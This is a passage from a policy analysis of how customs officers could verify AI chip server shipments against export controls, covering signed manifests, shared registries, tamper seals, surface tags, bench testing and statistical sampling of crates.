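A digital manifest can be copied exactly. Suppose the 240 chips reach Indonesia with a valid manifest. A week later, a smuggler sends 30 other servers through Kuala Lumpur with a copy of that manifest and a forged waybill with the same number. All the signatures are valid. If the officer tests a chip, its key will not match any on the list, but if the officer only scans the code and counts the crates, the servers will go through.

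In a second version, the Indonesian buyer sends the real servers back out through Malaysia and presents the old manifest as if this were their first journey. The chips match the manifest, so they pass the chip test as well. The validity dates would help only after the manifest expired, and an offline device can store a record of its own scans but not of what an officer accepted at another airport.

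A registry closes this gap by keeping a shared history. The officer's device sends the manifest number and the registry returns its status. In this case the status would be "arrived in Indonesia", and the officer could hold the goods. The registry has to check whether the events come in a possible order rather than just count scans, because even a manifest used honestly passes through three customs services in the example. When two officers scan the same manifest at almost the same moment, the registry must record one scan first and warn the other officer.

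### What the registry records

*Supply Chain Traceability* (Pease, Wallace and colleagues, 2025), an earlier draft of NIST's framework, defines five kinds of event record: make, assemble, ship, receive and employ (putting the product into service). Each record links to the earlier records it depends on. The draft lists splits, transfers, refurbishment and disposal only as candidates for later versions, and it has no record for customs inspections. A registry for controlled chips would need to record all of these events.

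| Event | Who reports it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip maker | A listed chip that nobody made |
| Dispatch | Exporter | More chips than the licence allows |
| Border check | Customs | One manifest in two places |
| Arrival | Consignee and customs | Chips lost on the way |
| Resale | Seller and buyer | A buyer the licence does not cover |
| Split | Exporter | A chip in both parts or in neither |
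| Repair swap | Operator and repair centre | A "faulty" chip that disappears |
| Scrapping | Operator and recycler | A scrapped chip back in use |

Several events need reports from two parties. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (Thottungal Valapu, Saha and colleagues, 2024) proposes a two-step transfer to deal with theft in transit. The sender announces the transfer, but the registered owner changes only when the recipient confirms that the goods have arrived. If the Indonesian operator confirmed only 232 of the 240 chips, the other eight would remain registered to the exporter, who would have to explain where the server containing them had gone.

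The rule works when sender and recipient have opposing interests. A dishonest buyer could confirm receipt of all 240 chips and have them delivered elsewhere. Customs in Indonesia should therefore confirm the arrival too, and the operator should later show that the chips respond from the licensed data centre. An operator could similarly report a working chip as shredded and sell it. A report from an independent recycler would make this harder, and an officer would discover the lie if the chip's key ever responded to a check again.

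### A repair swap

Three months after delivery, the third chip in server 6, listed in record 43, fails. The builder sends a replacement from Taiwan, and the operator returns the faulty module. Each crosses a border with its own manifest, which contains a single chip record.

| Day | Event | Chips registered to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Operator reports the fault | 240 |
| 5 | Builder dispatches the replacement | 240 |
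| 9 | Operator confirms its arrival | 241 |
| 10 | Operator installs it and dispatches the faulty chip | 241 |
| 16 | Repair centre confirms receipt of the faulty chip | 240 |

The original manifest stays unchanged, and the builder signs a new record for server 6 that contains the replacement's key in third place and the hash of the old record. An inspector who later finds an unexpected key in the server can look up the reason.

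For a week the operator has 241 chips under a licence for 240, so the licence must allow temporary replacements. It should also set a deadline for returning the faulty chip, because a smuggler could report a working chip as faulty, receive a new one and sell the old one. If the count were still 241 after 30 days, the registry would alert the agency.

The swap exposes a weakness in the scheme. A dead chip cannot sign a random number, so the repair centre may have only the printed serial number to identify it, and a dishonest operator could return a broken module with a copied label. The chip maker might be able to read an identifier from the damaged silicon, but doing this for every repair would be expensive. It would be cheaper to compare each operator's failure rate with the maker's normal rate and examine the returned modules where the difference is large.

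### A split consignment

Suppose the aircraft leaving Kuala Lumpur has room for only 20 of the 30 crates, and the other ten must wait a day. If both loads travelled with the original manifest, the Indonesian officer would receive 160 chips with a list of 240 and would have to take someone's word for the other 80.

The exporter instead signs two new manifests from Taiwan. The first covers servers 1 to 20 (160 chips) and the second covers servers 21 to 30 (80 chips). Both refer to the hash of the original. The registry checks that 160 + 80 = 240, that no chip appears twice, and that the licence and end user are unchanged. It then marks the original as "replaced", so nobody can use it again.

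The hash tree makes it easy to prove that each part comes from the original list. The officer's device can calculate most of the tree from the first 160 records and needs only two more hashes (64 bytes in total), one for records 161 to 192 and one for all later records. The second load also needs two hashes, one for records 1 to 128 and one for records 129 to 160.

If a forwarder diverts the ten waiting crates, the second manifest stays open in the registry. The Indonesian officer would know on the first day that 80 chips were still due, and Malaysian customs would receive an alert when the deadline passed. The alert would come much earlier than a check at the data centre, though possibly after a flight carrying the chips had left.

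### One registry, linked registries or a public log

A record of ten million chips with ten events each, at 500 bytes per event, would take 50 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Most of the cost would come from security, user accounts, support for companies, and staff to investigate mismatches.

| Design | Cost | Secrecy | Trust between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central registry | Lowest | One operator sees all customers and locations | Everyone depends on that operator |
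| Linked national registries | Higher, since each country runs its own | Each country keeps its own data | A country can still report false events |
| Public append-only log | Low to run, but awkward to design | Hashes hide names, but not the number of entries | Anyone can detect deleted or altered entries |

A central registry would be best at catching a manifest presented twice, because every query would go to the same place. BIS is the obvious operator, although it would need legal power to demand the reports. Bills in Congress might provide some of that power. If BIS ran the registry, Malaysia would depend on the United States for access and could lose it in a trade dispute, while the United States would gain a detailed view of Malaysia's data centres. An international operator might be more acceptable. ICAO's directory, which has a board of 15 participants, shows that states can run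 a shared system of this sort. However, it distributes public keys, whereas a chip registry would hold commercial secrets and the locations of very valuable goods.

With linked national registries, Malaysia would store its own records and query Taiwan's registry about a manifest only when the goods arrived. This is close to the approach of Pease and colleagues, and it suits companies that do not want a foreign government to see all their sales. The main risk is that a registry confirms arrivals that never happened. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues designed their system for separate groups of companies that do not fully trust one another. It gives each participant a reputation score that rises in small steps and falls steeply after misconduct. Customs services could use a similar score to decide whose shipments to inspect.

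A public append-only log is a list whose operator can add entries but cannot secretly remove them. The operator puts the entries in a hash tree and regularly publishes the signed root. Anyone who kept yesterday's root can ask for a short proof that today's tree still contains all of yesterday's entries. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

Recording individual chips in a public log is difficult because the log should show when a chip appears twice without letting outsiders track it. If the log contained a plain hash of each chip's public key, anyone with the device certificate could calculate the same hash and follow the chip from country to country. Adding a new random salt before hashing each entry would prevent that, but the same chip would then have a different hash every time, so the log could not show that it had appeared twice. With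 either method, competitors could estimate sales from the number and timing of entries.

The most promising arrangement is probably for national registries to hold the records, answer questions about particular manifests, and each publish a single root hash of its whole database every day. The hash would reveal nothing about customers, but if a government later deleted an embarrassing shipment, its database would no longer match the hashes it had published. False reports would still be possible, as would sales to countries outside the system. After such a sale, the chip's recorded history would stop, and the last registered holder would have to account for it.

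## Reading identities in boxed, unpowered hardware

A chip needs power to sign an officer's random number, but servers travel switched off in sealed crates. So at first, the officer in Kuala Lumpur cannot test any of the 240 key hashes in the manifest.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Untrusted Analog Components Add Risks For Critical Infrastructure* distinguishes identities inside the silicon, which need power, from marks on the outside, which a camera, an infrared detector or an X-ray machine can read. An outside mark can show that nobody has opened or exchanged an object since the mark was applied, but not that the chips were genuine at that time. Someone could seal a dummy server, so the mark's value depends on an earlier test with the power on. If an auditor in Taiwan watches the server builder test all eight chips, close the lid and seal it, an intact seal in Kuala Lumpur is good indirect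 evidence that the chips are genuine.

### Labels and seals

The officer can start by scanning the crate's bar code and comparing the number with the manifest, which takes a phone and a few seconds. This catches honest mistakes, such as a crate on the wrong flight, but a smuggler can print the right label for any crate.

Checking the seal takes a few more minutes. The officer compares its number with the manifest, tugs at it and looks for damage. A tamper-indicating seal has to show that someone has been inside, but it doesn't have to keep them out.

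Ordinary seals have performed poorly in tests. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, summarises 15 years of work at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. His team studied 244 kinds of seal and found a way to open every one and then reseal or replace it without being caught by the usual inspection. The fastest attack on each seal took a median of 43 seconds for one practised person with simple tools. Each extra dollar in a seal's price added only 0.3 seconds on average.

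These figures are 20 years old and may exaggerate a smuggler's chances. The team confirmed only 7 percent of its 393 attacks in rigorous blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals, and judged another 34 percent successful from its own experience. But a smuggler needs only one attack that works on the seal in use. Johnston also found simple, cheap countermeasures to 60 percent of the attacks, mostly changes in how people install and inspect seals. Customs services would therefore probably gain more from training officers on samples of attacked seals than from buying expensive seals.

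The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, relies heavily on seals. It verified more than 17,000 passive seals in 2021, according to Wagman's *Small device, big effect*. Its traditional metal seal has unique markings on the inside, and an inspector has to cut it off and bring it to Vienna for checking. This would take too long for a crate with a connecting flight.

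The agency's newer seal suits customs much better. The inspector takes three reference photographs when attaching it, and on a later visit compares them with new ones on the spot. The IAEA also uses COBRA, a fibre-optic seal that cuts some of its fibres at random as it closes. Inspectors can check it on location too.

A chip scheme could copy the photographic method. The builder would photograph each crate's seal in Taiwan, and the manifest would include a hash of each photograph. Customs could use the hashes to check that the reference photographs had not been altered, but not to compare them with new photographs, because two photographs of the same seal never match bit for bit. For that, customs would also need the reference photographs (90 for 30 crates) and comparison software.

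More sensitive seals bring more false alarms. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype from Sandia National Laboratories that contains randomly arranged coloured beads. If someone breaks into the seal, air turns the beads black. Of 83 prototypes, one changed colour with no tampering, and four more did so when the team threaded the wire through them. Others darkened over three to four months at room temperature, or within days at 55°C. Air freight is quick enough to avoid the slow darkening, but the beads might still darken if a crate sits on hot tarmac. After each false alarm, the officer would have to run a much slower test.

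### Surface fingerprints

Inspectors can also put a random pattern directly on the equipment. *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication* (Merkle, Horak and colleagues, 2010) describes a tag that American researchers first developed for nuclear weapons treaties. An inspector applies resin mixed with shiny particles of iron ore, lets it harden, and photographs the reflections under light from several directions. A forger would have to reproduce the position and angle of each particle.

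In 1,543 trials on three genuine tags, the automated reader completed 86 percent of its readings, and every completed reading matched. Most failures occurred because the software could not read the label printed beside the particles, which a better bar code might fix. The trials did not measure how reliably the reader rejects copies. The team also tested how well the resin sticks to circuit boards and microchips. The traditional mixture, which contains the most particles, held least firmly.

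Similar products exist for electronics. Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* (2019) describes the start-up DUST Identity, which makes tags from microscopic diamond dust. A manufacturer can spray the tags on, apply them by dipping or attach them as stickers. Michael Kozicki of Arizona State University told Semiconductor Engineering that his company was working on reflective dots for parts too small for an ordinary label.

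Some objects can be identified without an added tag. *Laser based Monitoring of UF6 cylinders* (2009) describes a laser scanner that recognises containers by the microscopic structure of their surface. The containers hold uranium hexafluoride, the material that enrichment plants process. The paper reports that each container has its own pattern, which survives extreme conditions. *Container Weld Identification using Portable Laser Scanners* applies the same idea to welds.

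*Coherent scanning interferometry for copper canister authentication and applied forensics* examines the tiny scratches that an engraving tool leaves at the bottom of each character. Checking these scratches might make an engraved serial number on a server much harder to fake, because a forger who engraved the same number would leave different scratches. But the instrument can resolve heights below a nanometre, so a cargo shed, where passing forklifts cause vibration, is a poor place to use it.

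The position of the mark probably matters more than its type. A mark on the side of a chassis identifies only the chassis, and someone could still replace all eight chips inside. A resin tag across the join between the lid and the chassis would both identify the server and seal it, since anyone who lifted the lid would break the tag. The officer would have to open the crate but not the server, and could photograph the tag in a minute or two. Combined with a factory test, such a tag looks like the best check available without power.

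### Weighing and X-rays

A floor scale can detect a missing circuit board. NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* lists a B200 baseboard with its eight GPUs at 32 kilograms. Removing a board of that weight from a 130-kilogram server would cut the server's weight by about a quarter. A single missing module is harder to notice. By that figure, each module weighs less than 4 kilograms, and damp packaging or an extra pallet board could hide the difference. A thief can also replace the missing weight with scrap steel.

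Weighing would work better if the manifest listed the weight of each crate as it left the factory. The air waybill normally gives only the total for the shipment, so a heavy crate could compensate for a light one.

An X-ray also shows the shape of the contents, which makes scrap steel easier to spot. An officer could compare the images of the 30 crates with one another, or with an image taken at the airport in Taiwan, and open any crates that looked different. This would catch an empty chassis or a missing board, but not a convincing dummy server.

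X-ray equipment can read some identity marks, but cargo scanners, which image whole crates, are too coarse to show marks this small. Richard Beaudry of Digitho, a company that prints a unique code on each chip during manufacture, told Semiconductor Engineering that infrared or X-ray equipment can read the code later unless opaque layers block it. Reading the code requires a close view of a single component.

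### Radio tags and the SHIELD programme

Radio tags on crates and pallets are common, and some models can prove that they hold a secret key. The current standard for long-range tags includes a command for this, but *Algebraic Cryptanalysis and RFID Authentication* points out that the standard leaves the choice of cipher open, so customs services would have to agree on one. Since a closed metal chassis blocks most radio signals, an officer could generally read such a tag only if it were attached to the outside of the server. Someone could move a tag attached there to another server, unless removal destroyed the tag.

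The US defence research agency DARPA tried to put a radio tag inside the chip's package. DARPA's *Tiny, Cheap, Foolproof* (2014) announced a programme against counterfeit parts in military equipment, SHIELD (Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense). It invited proposals for a "dielet", a chip 100 micrometres square, about the width of a human hair. The dielet would cost less than a cent and have no electrical connection to the chip it protected. Defense One's *DARPA doubles down on anti-counterfeiting program* (2015) lists contracts of $12.3 million for Northrop Grumman, $6.8 million for SRI International and $4.1 million for Charles Stark Draper Laboratory.

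The check has four steps:

1. The inspector holds a probe close to the package. Its radio field powers the dielet, which sends a serial number.
2. A phone passes the serial number to a central server, which sends back a challenge.
3. The dielet encrypts the challenge with its secret key and adds readings from its tamper sensors.
4. The central server checks the answer.

The sensors record events even while the dielet has no power. According to RFID Journal's *DOD Sees Tiny RFID Chip as a Way to Verify Electronics* (2016), one sensor was meant to register temperatures of at least 220°C, which a part would probably reach if someone removed it from an old board and reused it.

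The technology worked, at least as a prototype. *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology* (Bernstein, Kane and Lantman, 2018) shows a dielet that holds a 256-bit secret key and is built into the package of a Xilinx programmable chip. A complete check took one to two seconds, including the internet connection. AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics* reports that SHIELD reached technology readiness level 6, which generally means a prototype that works in realistic conditions, and that DARPA was looking for partners to deploy it.

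It is less certain that the dielets met their cost target. The programme's manager, Serge Leef, told AFCEA that a dielet cost less than one cent, but Route Fifty described one cent as a target. RFID Journal put the expected yield at 3.5 million dielets per silicon wafer. At one cent each, a wafer's dielets would sell for $35,000, so the price seems plausible in large volumes. Inserting the dielets into packages, buying probes and running the central server would cost extra.

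Northrop Grumman had hoped full-scale production could begin in 2019. DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense*, a page the agency no longer maintains, lists the programme as complete. No AI chipmaker appears to have announced a product containing a dielet.

Even if Nvidia adopted the design, it would only partly suit inspections in a cargo shed. The probe has to come close to the package, which in an AI server is under a large heat sink or a liquid-cooled plate, so the officer would have to open the server and perhaps dismantle the cooling. The maker could put the dielet at the edge of the circuit board, but it would then identify the board rather than the GPU.

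The dielet also shares a secret key with the central server, so an officer could not check its answer offline, as they could with a device certificate. A thief who copied the server's keys could imitate every dielet. Leef said that the dielet can detect X-rays, and airports X-ray a great deal of cargo, so an ordinary security scan might set off the tamper sensors unless the designers allowed for it.

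### What standby power reveals

A server's baseboard management controller, the small computer for remote maintenance, normally receives power as soon as the server is plugged in, before anyone presses the power button. The officer could open the crate, plug in a power cable, connect a laptop and read a list of components from the controller. With practice, this might take 15 minutes per server.

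On at least some current servers, the list omits the controlled chips. Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support article that covers three GPU server models, says that the controller's inventory omits the H100 baseboard by design while the server is off. An officer who saw no GPUs in the list could not tell whether somebody had removed them or the server was working normally. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* lists a device inventory among the functions of the controller in the newer DGX B300, but that system's GPUs may not appear on standby either. The same controller can switch the server on remotely, but the inspection would then become a full power test.

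Network components may be easier to identify, since NVIDIA lets the controller request signed reports from some of them. If such a component returned a signed report on standby, the officer would know that the component was genuine. This check could expose a crude dummy server, but a smuggler could defeat it by putting one real network card in each dummy. The officer would also need the controller's password, which the exporter would have to send to customs separately from the goods.

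Many circuit boards also carry a small memory chip that stores the serial number and model. With the lid off, a technician can usually power and read the memory chip with a clip-on device, but this gives only an electronic serial number, which someone with similar equipment can often rewrite.

### Starting a server on a test bench

To test the fused keys, customs officers have to start the server. They would lift it out of the crate, connect power and a management cable, and load the software that runs the challenge-response test. Cisco's setup guide for a current GPU server covers signing in to the management controller, installing an operating system and validating the GPUs. Officers could shorten the setup by starting every server from a drive prepared by customs, which would also avoid running untrusted software from the server's own disk.

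A correct response from all eight GPUs is the strongest evidence available, and inspectors can get it without opening the lid. Each server might take 60 to 90 minutes, including unpacking and repacking, so testing all 30 at one bench would take 30 to 45 hours. A server can also fail the test for innocent reasons, such as a part that came loose in transit.

An air-cooled server can run this check outside a data centre. NVIDIA gives a maximum of 1,000 watts for each B200, or 8 kilowatts for eight, while a standard Malaysian socket supplies about 3 kilowatts. But signing a number takes very little computing, so the GPUs would draw far less than their maximum. The inspection bench would still need good ventilation for the fans and several heavy-duty outlets, because these servers divide the load between several power supplies.

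Liquid-cooled racks are much harder to test at the border. The 72-GPU DGX GB200 rack consumes about 120 kilowatts (NVIDIA, 2025). Power shelves convert the mains supply to direct current at about 50 volts and send it along a metal bar to the trays, while pipes carry coolant to the GPUs. An inspector could remove one of the 18 compute trays and test its four GPUs, but only with a matching power supply and cooling loop. Airports don't have this equipment, though the factory presumably does. Someone would also have to drain the tray before it flew on. For these racks, applying a seal after a factory test and then running a powered test at the data centre is more realistic than testing them at the border.

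### Removing a single module

If a server will not start, the officer could in principle remove one GPU module and test it separately, but this is laborious in a liquid-cooled server. Lenovo's *Remove the B200 GPU baseboard* calls for a trained technician, a second person and a lift that can hold 181 kilograms. They must remove the covers, the fans, the main processors, the power assembly and three cooling modules before unscrewing the board. They then loosen four screws on the GPU in a fixed order, using a screwdriver set to the right torque. Reassembly requires new thermal pads and special brackets for handling the GPUs.

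The technician would then need a reader that could power the module, cool it and exchange messages with it. No such reader for customs appears to be on sale. Even with such a reader, the team would need several hours to test one chip, while it could test eight chips in a working server in less time.

Avellar and Grunewald consider it a small burden for data centres to remove randomly chosen chips and send them in when BIS asks. They argue that data centres already have a routine for swapping GPUs, citing a study of 1,056 GPUs in which the operator replaced about 0.45 percent a year. This is convincing for a data centre with technicians and spare parts, but not for a cargo shed, which has neither.

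GPUs on plug-in boards are the exception, because an officer can take one out of its box and put it in a customs test computer with a standard slot, power and suitable airflow. The test might take 20 minutes. Because the computer belongs to customs, the officer also avoids any altered software or hidden radio in the shipper's server.

### Static damage, warranty and liability

Any method that involves opening a server can damage it. The NVIDIA guide recommends a workstation protected against static electricity, or at least a grounded wrist strap, because a discharge can harm components. It also limits servicing to technically qualified people and tells them to unplug every power cord before opening the chassis, since standby power stays on when the server is off. Static damage may not show at once, so a chip could pass the test in Kuala Lumpur and fail a month later in Indonesia, and it would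 be hard to prove whether the inspection caused the failure.

Lenovo's *Parts list* specifies that only trained service technicians may install certain parts. Depending on the contract, a manufacturer might refuse a warranty claim if an untrained officer had handled one of them. With servers worth $400,000 each, that uncertainty would make both customs and shippers cautious.

The safest arrangement would be for a manufacturer-approved technician to handle the hardware while the officer chooses the server and supplies the random number. A dishonest technician could damage the equipment or pretend it won't start, but could not produce a valid signature without a genuine key. A photograph before opening and a second test after reassembly would help settle later disputes.

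### The methods compared

The times below are estimates for one crate or server, with trained staff and equipment ready. Only the reading time for a SHIELD dielet comes from a published demonstration.

| Method | Strength of proof | Time | What the officer must open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the crate label | Very weak | Seconds | Nothing |
| Check an ordinary seal | Weak | 2–3 minutes | Nothing |
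| Compare photographs of a crate seal | Moderate, if someone tested the chips before sealing | 5 minutes | Nothing |
| Compare photographs of a tag across the server's lid | Moderate to good, on the same condition | 10 minutes | Crate |
| Weigh the crate | Weak | 5 minutes | Nothing |
| X-ray the crate | Weak to moderate | 5–10 minutes | Nothing |
| Read a SHIELD-type dielet | Good for the package, but no AI chip appears to have one | 1–2 seconds per chip, after opening | Crate, server and perhaps the cooling |
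| Query the management controller on standby | Weak for GPUs | 15 minutes | Crate |
| Read the board's memory chip | Weak | 20–30 minutes | Crate and server |
| Test a plug-in board in a customs computer | Strong | 20 minutes | Box |
| Start an air-cooled server on a bench | Strong for all eight chips | 60–90 minutes | Crate |
| Remove one module and test it in a reader | Strong for one chip, if a reader existed | Several hours | Crate, server and cooling |

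## The inspection at the border, step by step

Testing all 30 servers would take 30 to 45 hours on one test bench, and the connecting flight to Indonesia may leave the same evening. Customs in Kuala Lumpur therefore has to check as much as possible with software and by inspecting the crates, and bench-test only a few servers. No customs service appears to have published a procedure for this, so the one described here is an illustration, although Malaysian law already provides for some of its steps.

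After each check, customs can release the goods to the next stage, hold them until somebody answers a specific question, or refer the case to investigators and keep the goods as evidence.

| Check | Outcome of a failure | Whom customs tells |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manifest signature | Hold | Exporter, then Taiwanese customs |
| 2. Licence and Malaysian permit | Hold | Malaysia's trade ministry and BIS |
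| 3. Names of the parties | Refer | Malaysia's trade ministry and BIS |
| 4. Route and air waybill | Hold | Exporter and airline |
| 5. Revocation | Hold | The authority that certified the signer |
| 6. Registry status | Refer | Customs in Taiwan and Indonesia |
| 7. Crates and seals | Hold, and test the affected servers | Exporter and airline |
| 8. Chip test | Hold for an unexpected genuine chip, refer for a dummy server | Exporter for a hold; trade ministry, BIS and Taiwanese customs for a referral |

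Software runs the first six checks before the aircraft lands. Customs would pick only some consignments for a chip test, so most that pass the seventh check would leave on the next flight. In a referral, customs should not warn the exporter, who might then move other goods.

### Before the aircraft lands

Where MITI's 30-day notice rule applies, the paperwork starts a month earlier. The ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat replies by email on whether the shipment needs a permit, according to Rahmat Lim. The builder probably hasn't packed the crates by then, so the first form could give only the model and number of chips. The signed manifest would follow when the plane leaves Taiwan, giving customs about five hours to run the software and question the exporter before the plane lands.

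A failed signature may only mean the file arrived damaged, so customs should ask for another copy before holding any goods. The licence check compares the end user, the data centre and the number of chips with BIS's signed licence. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could automate much of the document comparison they propose. Ordinary software can compare the fixed fields of a manifest, but a language model might help with invoices and letters.

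A missing licence number does not always mean a violation. If the Indonesian data centre belonged to a company with a US parent, the November 2026 rule could exempt the sale, provided the exporter filed its reports. Morrison Foerster also mentions a conditional 30-day exception for shipments already in transit when the rule took effect. The manifest therefore needs a field stating why no licence applies, and customs should ask BIS to confirm the reason, since BIS will not have signed anything for the software to check.

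A match with a blacklisted name is more serious. In November 2026 the US government blacklisted the Singapore-based company Megaspeed International and six affiliates over suspected diversion to China, The News International reported. Software can catch those seven names, but not a newly founded shell company.

The route check compares the air waybill number with the one in the manifest. The numbers would differ if a forwarder issued a new waybill in Kuala Lumpur. The *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010), the draft of the act behind Malaysia's permit rules, limits its definition of transshipment to transfers under a through waybill or a similar document. But its definition of transit also covers goods that change aircraft without such a document, so the law would still cover the servers under a new waybill. Customs could hold them until the exporter signed a new manifest with the right number.

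The last two software checks look for revoked keys and for a manifest that another border post has already closed.

### In the cargo warehouse

Officers count the crates, scan their numbers and compare each seal with its reference photographs. At five minutes per crate, one officer needs two and a half hours for all 30. If a crate is missing, the airline may have left it behind, and the exporter can split the manifest. If the seal on crate 14 is broken, a forklift may have hit it. The officer should test server 14 in addition to the random sample, because counting it as part of the sample would mean one fewer server is chosen at random.

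The draw has to be unpredictable for the exporter and hard for a bribed officer to manipulate. One way is for customs headquarters to publish a random number *q* every hour, which applies to every consignment that landed in the previous hour. The officer's device then calculates

*H*(*R* ‖ *q* ‖ 1), *H*(*R* ‖ *q* ‖ 2), …

where *R* is the root of the manifest's hash tree. It divides each result by 30 and adds 1 to the remainder to get a server number, skipping repeats. Anyone with *R* and *q* can repeat the calculation, so an officer could not quietly draw again to avoid an awkward server.

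IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), an international standard for finding pests in traded plants, calls it unacceptable to repeat a correct sampling in the hope of a different result. Under the same rule for servers, a selected crate stays in the sample even if it is at the bottom of the stack, and an exporter whose server fails cannot ask for another draw.

Suppose the device picks servers 4, 6, 13, 21 and 28. A manufacturer-approved technician starts them at the bench. Customs should know the technician's name and credentials in advance. Avellar and Grunewald note that one defendant in the Super Micro case allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. The Malaysian bill entitles officers to any password they need to access computerised data, which would probably include the password for a server's management controller.

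The five tests take five to seven and a half hours at one bench. If all 40 chips give correct answers, the officer closes the crates with customs seals and releases the consignment. The five new seals do not match the manifest, so Malaysian customs has to sign a short addendum with the seals' numbers and photographs and send it to Indonesia. Without the addendum, the legitimate servers will fail the seal check there.

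If the case goes to investigators instead, officers don't have to move four tonnes of machinery, because the bill lets them seal goods where they found them if removal is impracticable. The bill also requires a signed list of the seized goods, which officers could print from the manifest with the test results added.

### How many servers to test

Let *N* be the number of servers, *D* the number of false ones and *n* the number that officers test. The chance of finding at least one false server is

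*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *D*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With three dummies among 30 servers, there are 80,730 ways to choose five genuine servers and 142,506 ways to choose any five. Five tests therefore miss all three dummies 57 percent of the time and find at least one 43 percent of the time.

| False servers among 30 | 1 test | 5 tests | 10 tests | Tests needed for 95% |
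|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 17% | 33% | 29 |
| 3 | 10% | 43% | 72% | 19 |
| 10 | 33% | 89% | 99% | 7 |
| 15 | 50% | 98% | Over 99% | 4 |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

If every server is a dummy, one test is enough to find out. Someone who replaces only three servers is much harder to catch, but gains $1.2 million worth of servers instead of $12 million. A 95 percent chance of catching that person requires 19 tests, which take 19 to 28.5 hours at one bench, longer than most shipments would wait for a connecting flight.

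The server is a better unit for sampling than the chip because one bench test covers all eight chips in a server. But sampling by server gives a smuggler a reason to concentrate false chips in a few servers. If a smuggler put one false chip in each of 24 servers, five tests would almost certainly find one. If the same 24 chips filled three servers, the smuggler would have a 57 percent chance of escaping detection in five tests.

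Testing a fixed percentage of servers works poorly for small consignments. If a tenth of the servers are false and customs tests a tenth, it would find at least one false server 28 percent of the time in a consignment of 30, and about 96 percent of the time in a consignment of 300. The IPPC standard uses the same formula for small lots. To detect a 10 percent infestation with 95 percent confidence, it prescribes testing 22 units from a lot of 50 but only 28 from a lot of 1,000.

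These figures assume that a tested dummy always fails. IPPC advises against assuming this for pests, and a relay to a real chip could defeat a careless server test. If the test caught only 80 percent of the dummies tested (an assumed rate), 19 tests would find at least one of three dummies 89 percent of the time instead of 96 percent. Under IPPC's method, customs would multiply the number of dummies by the test's success rate and round down. Here 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, so customs would plan for two dummies and need 23 tests.

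### Repeated shipments

A smuggling business has to get through the border many times. Suppose, as an illustration, that customs opens 5 percent of consignments at random and a smuggler sends 20. The chance that customs opens at least one is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 64 percent.

It takes 59 consignments to raise the chance of catching the smuggler at least once to 95 percent. If each smuggled consignment consists entirely of dummies, opening it and testing one server is enough to detect the fraud. If each contains three dummies and officers test five servers, the chance of at least one catch in 20 consignments falls to 35 percent.

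This is slow given the aim of export controls. On average, 19 smuggled consignments would pass before customs opened one, and dummies in those 19 could replace 4,560 diverted chips. CNAS argued in 2023 that smuggling into China should ideally stay at tens or hundreds of chips a year. A single consignment of 240 chips would make up much of that total.

Customs can improve its chances of finding dummy servers without more equipment by spreading its tests across more consignments. Suppose it has time for 25 tests among 100 consignments. If it tests five servers in each of five consignments, it has a 5 percent chance of discovering a given all-dummy consignment. If it tests one server in each of 25, the chance is 25 percent. For a consignment with only three dummies, spreading the tests raises the chance slightly, from 2.2 to 2.5 percent. However, it also delays more honest shippers, and fetching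 and unpacking a crate from each of 25 consignments takes extra work. One test per chosen consignment still looks like the better routine, with five or more when something is suspicious.

Risk scoring helps more. If customs opened 40 percent of the consignments from newly founded exporters, it would have a 78 percent chance of opening at least one of three such consignments. But smugglers can learn the criteria and buy an older company, so customs should still select some consignments at random. The IPPC accepts targeted samples for finding pests, but warns that they cannot support a statistical conclusion about the rest of the consignment.

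### Mismatches in honest consignments

Some genuine servers will not match their manifests, usually because a technician replaced a chip and nobody updated the record. If 1 percent of servers carry such an unrecorded repair swap, the share of honest 30-server consignments with at least one mismatch is

1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup> = 26 percent.

The 1 percent is an assumption, and the real rate would depend on the age of the servers. Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of 0.45 percent of GPUs a year, which means about 3.5 percent of eight-chip servers would receive a new GPU each year. For 1 percent of servers to have an unrecorded swap, owners would have to leave more than a quarter of swaps unrecorded. CNAS had earlier scaled up a figure from the maker's data sheet to estimate that about 5 percent of GPUs in heavy use fail each year. At that rate, a third of servers would receive a new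 GPU each year, and 1 percent would have an unrecorded swap even if owners reported 97 percent of swaps. The 0.45 percent figure is probably the better guide because it comes from observed replacements, but it describes only one fleet. Servers straight from the factory should have fewer swaps than either figure implies.

Officers who test only five servers would see a mismatch in about 5 percent of honest consignments. If smuggling is rare, and ten of 1,000 inspected consignments contain three dummies each, five tests per consignment would expose about four of the ten and raise about 49 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in ten would come from smuggling, so customs cannot treat every mismatch as a crime.

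Customs can tell a repair swap from a crude dummy by testing the chips. After a repair swap, seven chips give the expected responses, and the eighth has a valid certificate from the chip maker but is not on the list. A crude dummy has no genuine chips, so it cannot give valid responses. Customs can look up the eighth chip in the registry to find out where it belongs. If it came from the builder's stock of spare parts, the exporter corrects the server record and the goods can leave. If it belongs to a data centre in another country, or someone has reported it stolen, the officer refers the case.

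A server that does not start is harder to judge, because the cause could be a loose cable or a steel box full of scrap. The technician can check the cables and look under the lid. Meanwhile, the officer can test other servers from the consignment, but correct answers from them would not clear the one that failed. If nobody can explain the failure, customs should hold that crate and could release the others under a split manifest.

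CNAS says that in confirmed cases, BIS could respond to a failed chip inspection by investigating the chip's current and earlier owners, checking the owner's other facilities, or issuing a temporary denial order to stop a suspect buyer from acquiring more controlled chips.

### Checking without a network connection

An offline device can still check signatures and chip responses, but not whether someone has stolen a signing key or presented the same manifest at another airport.

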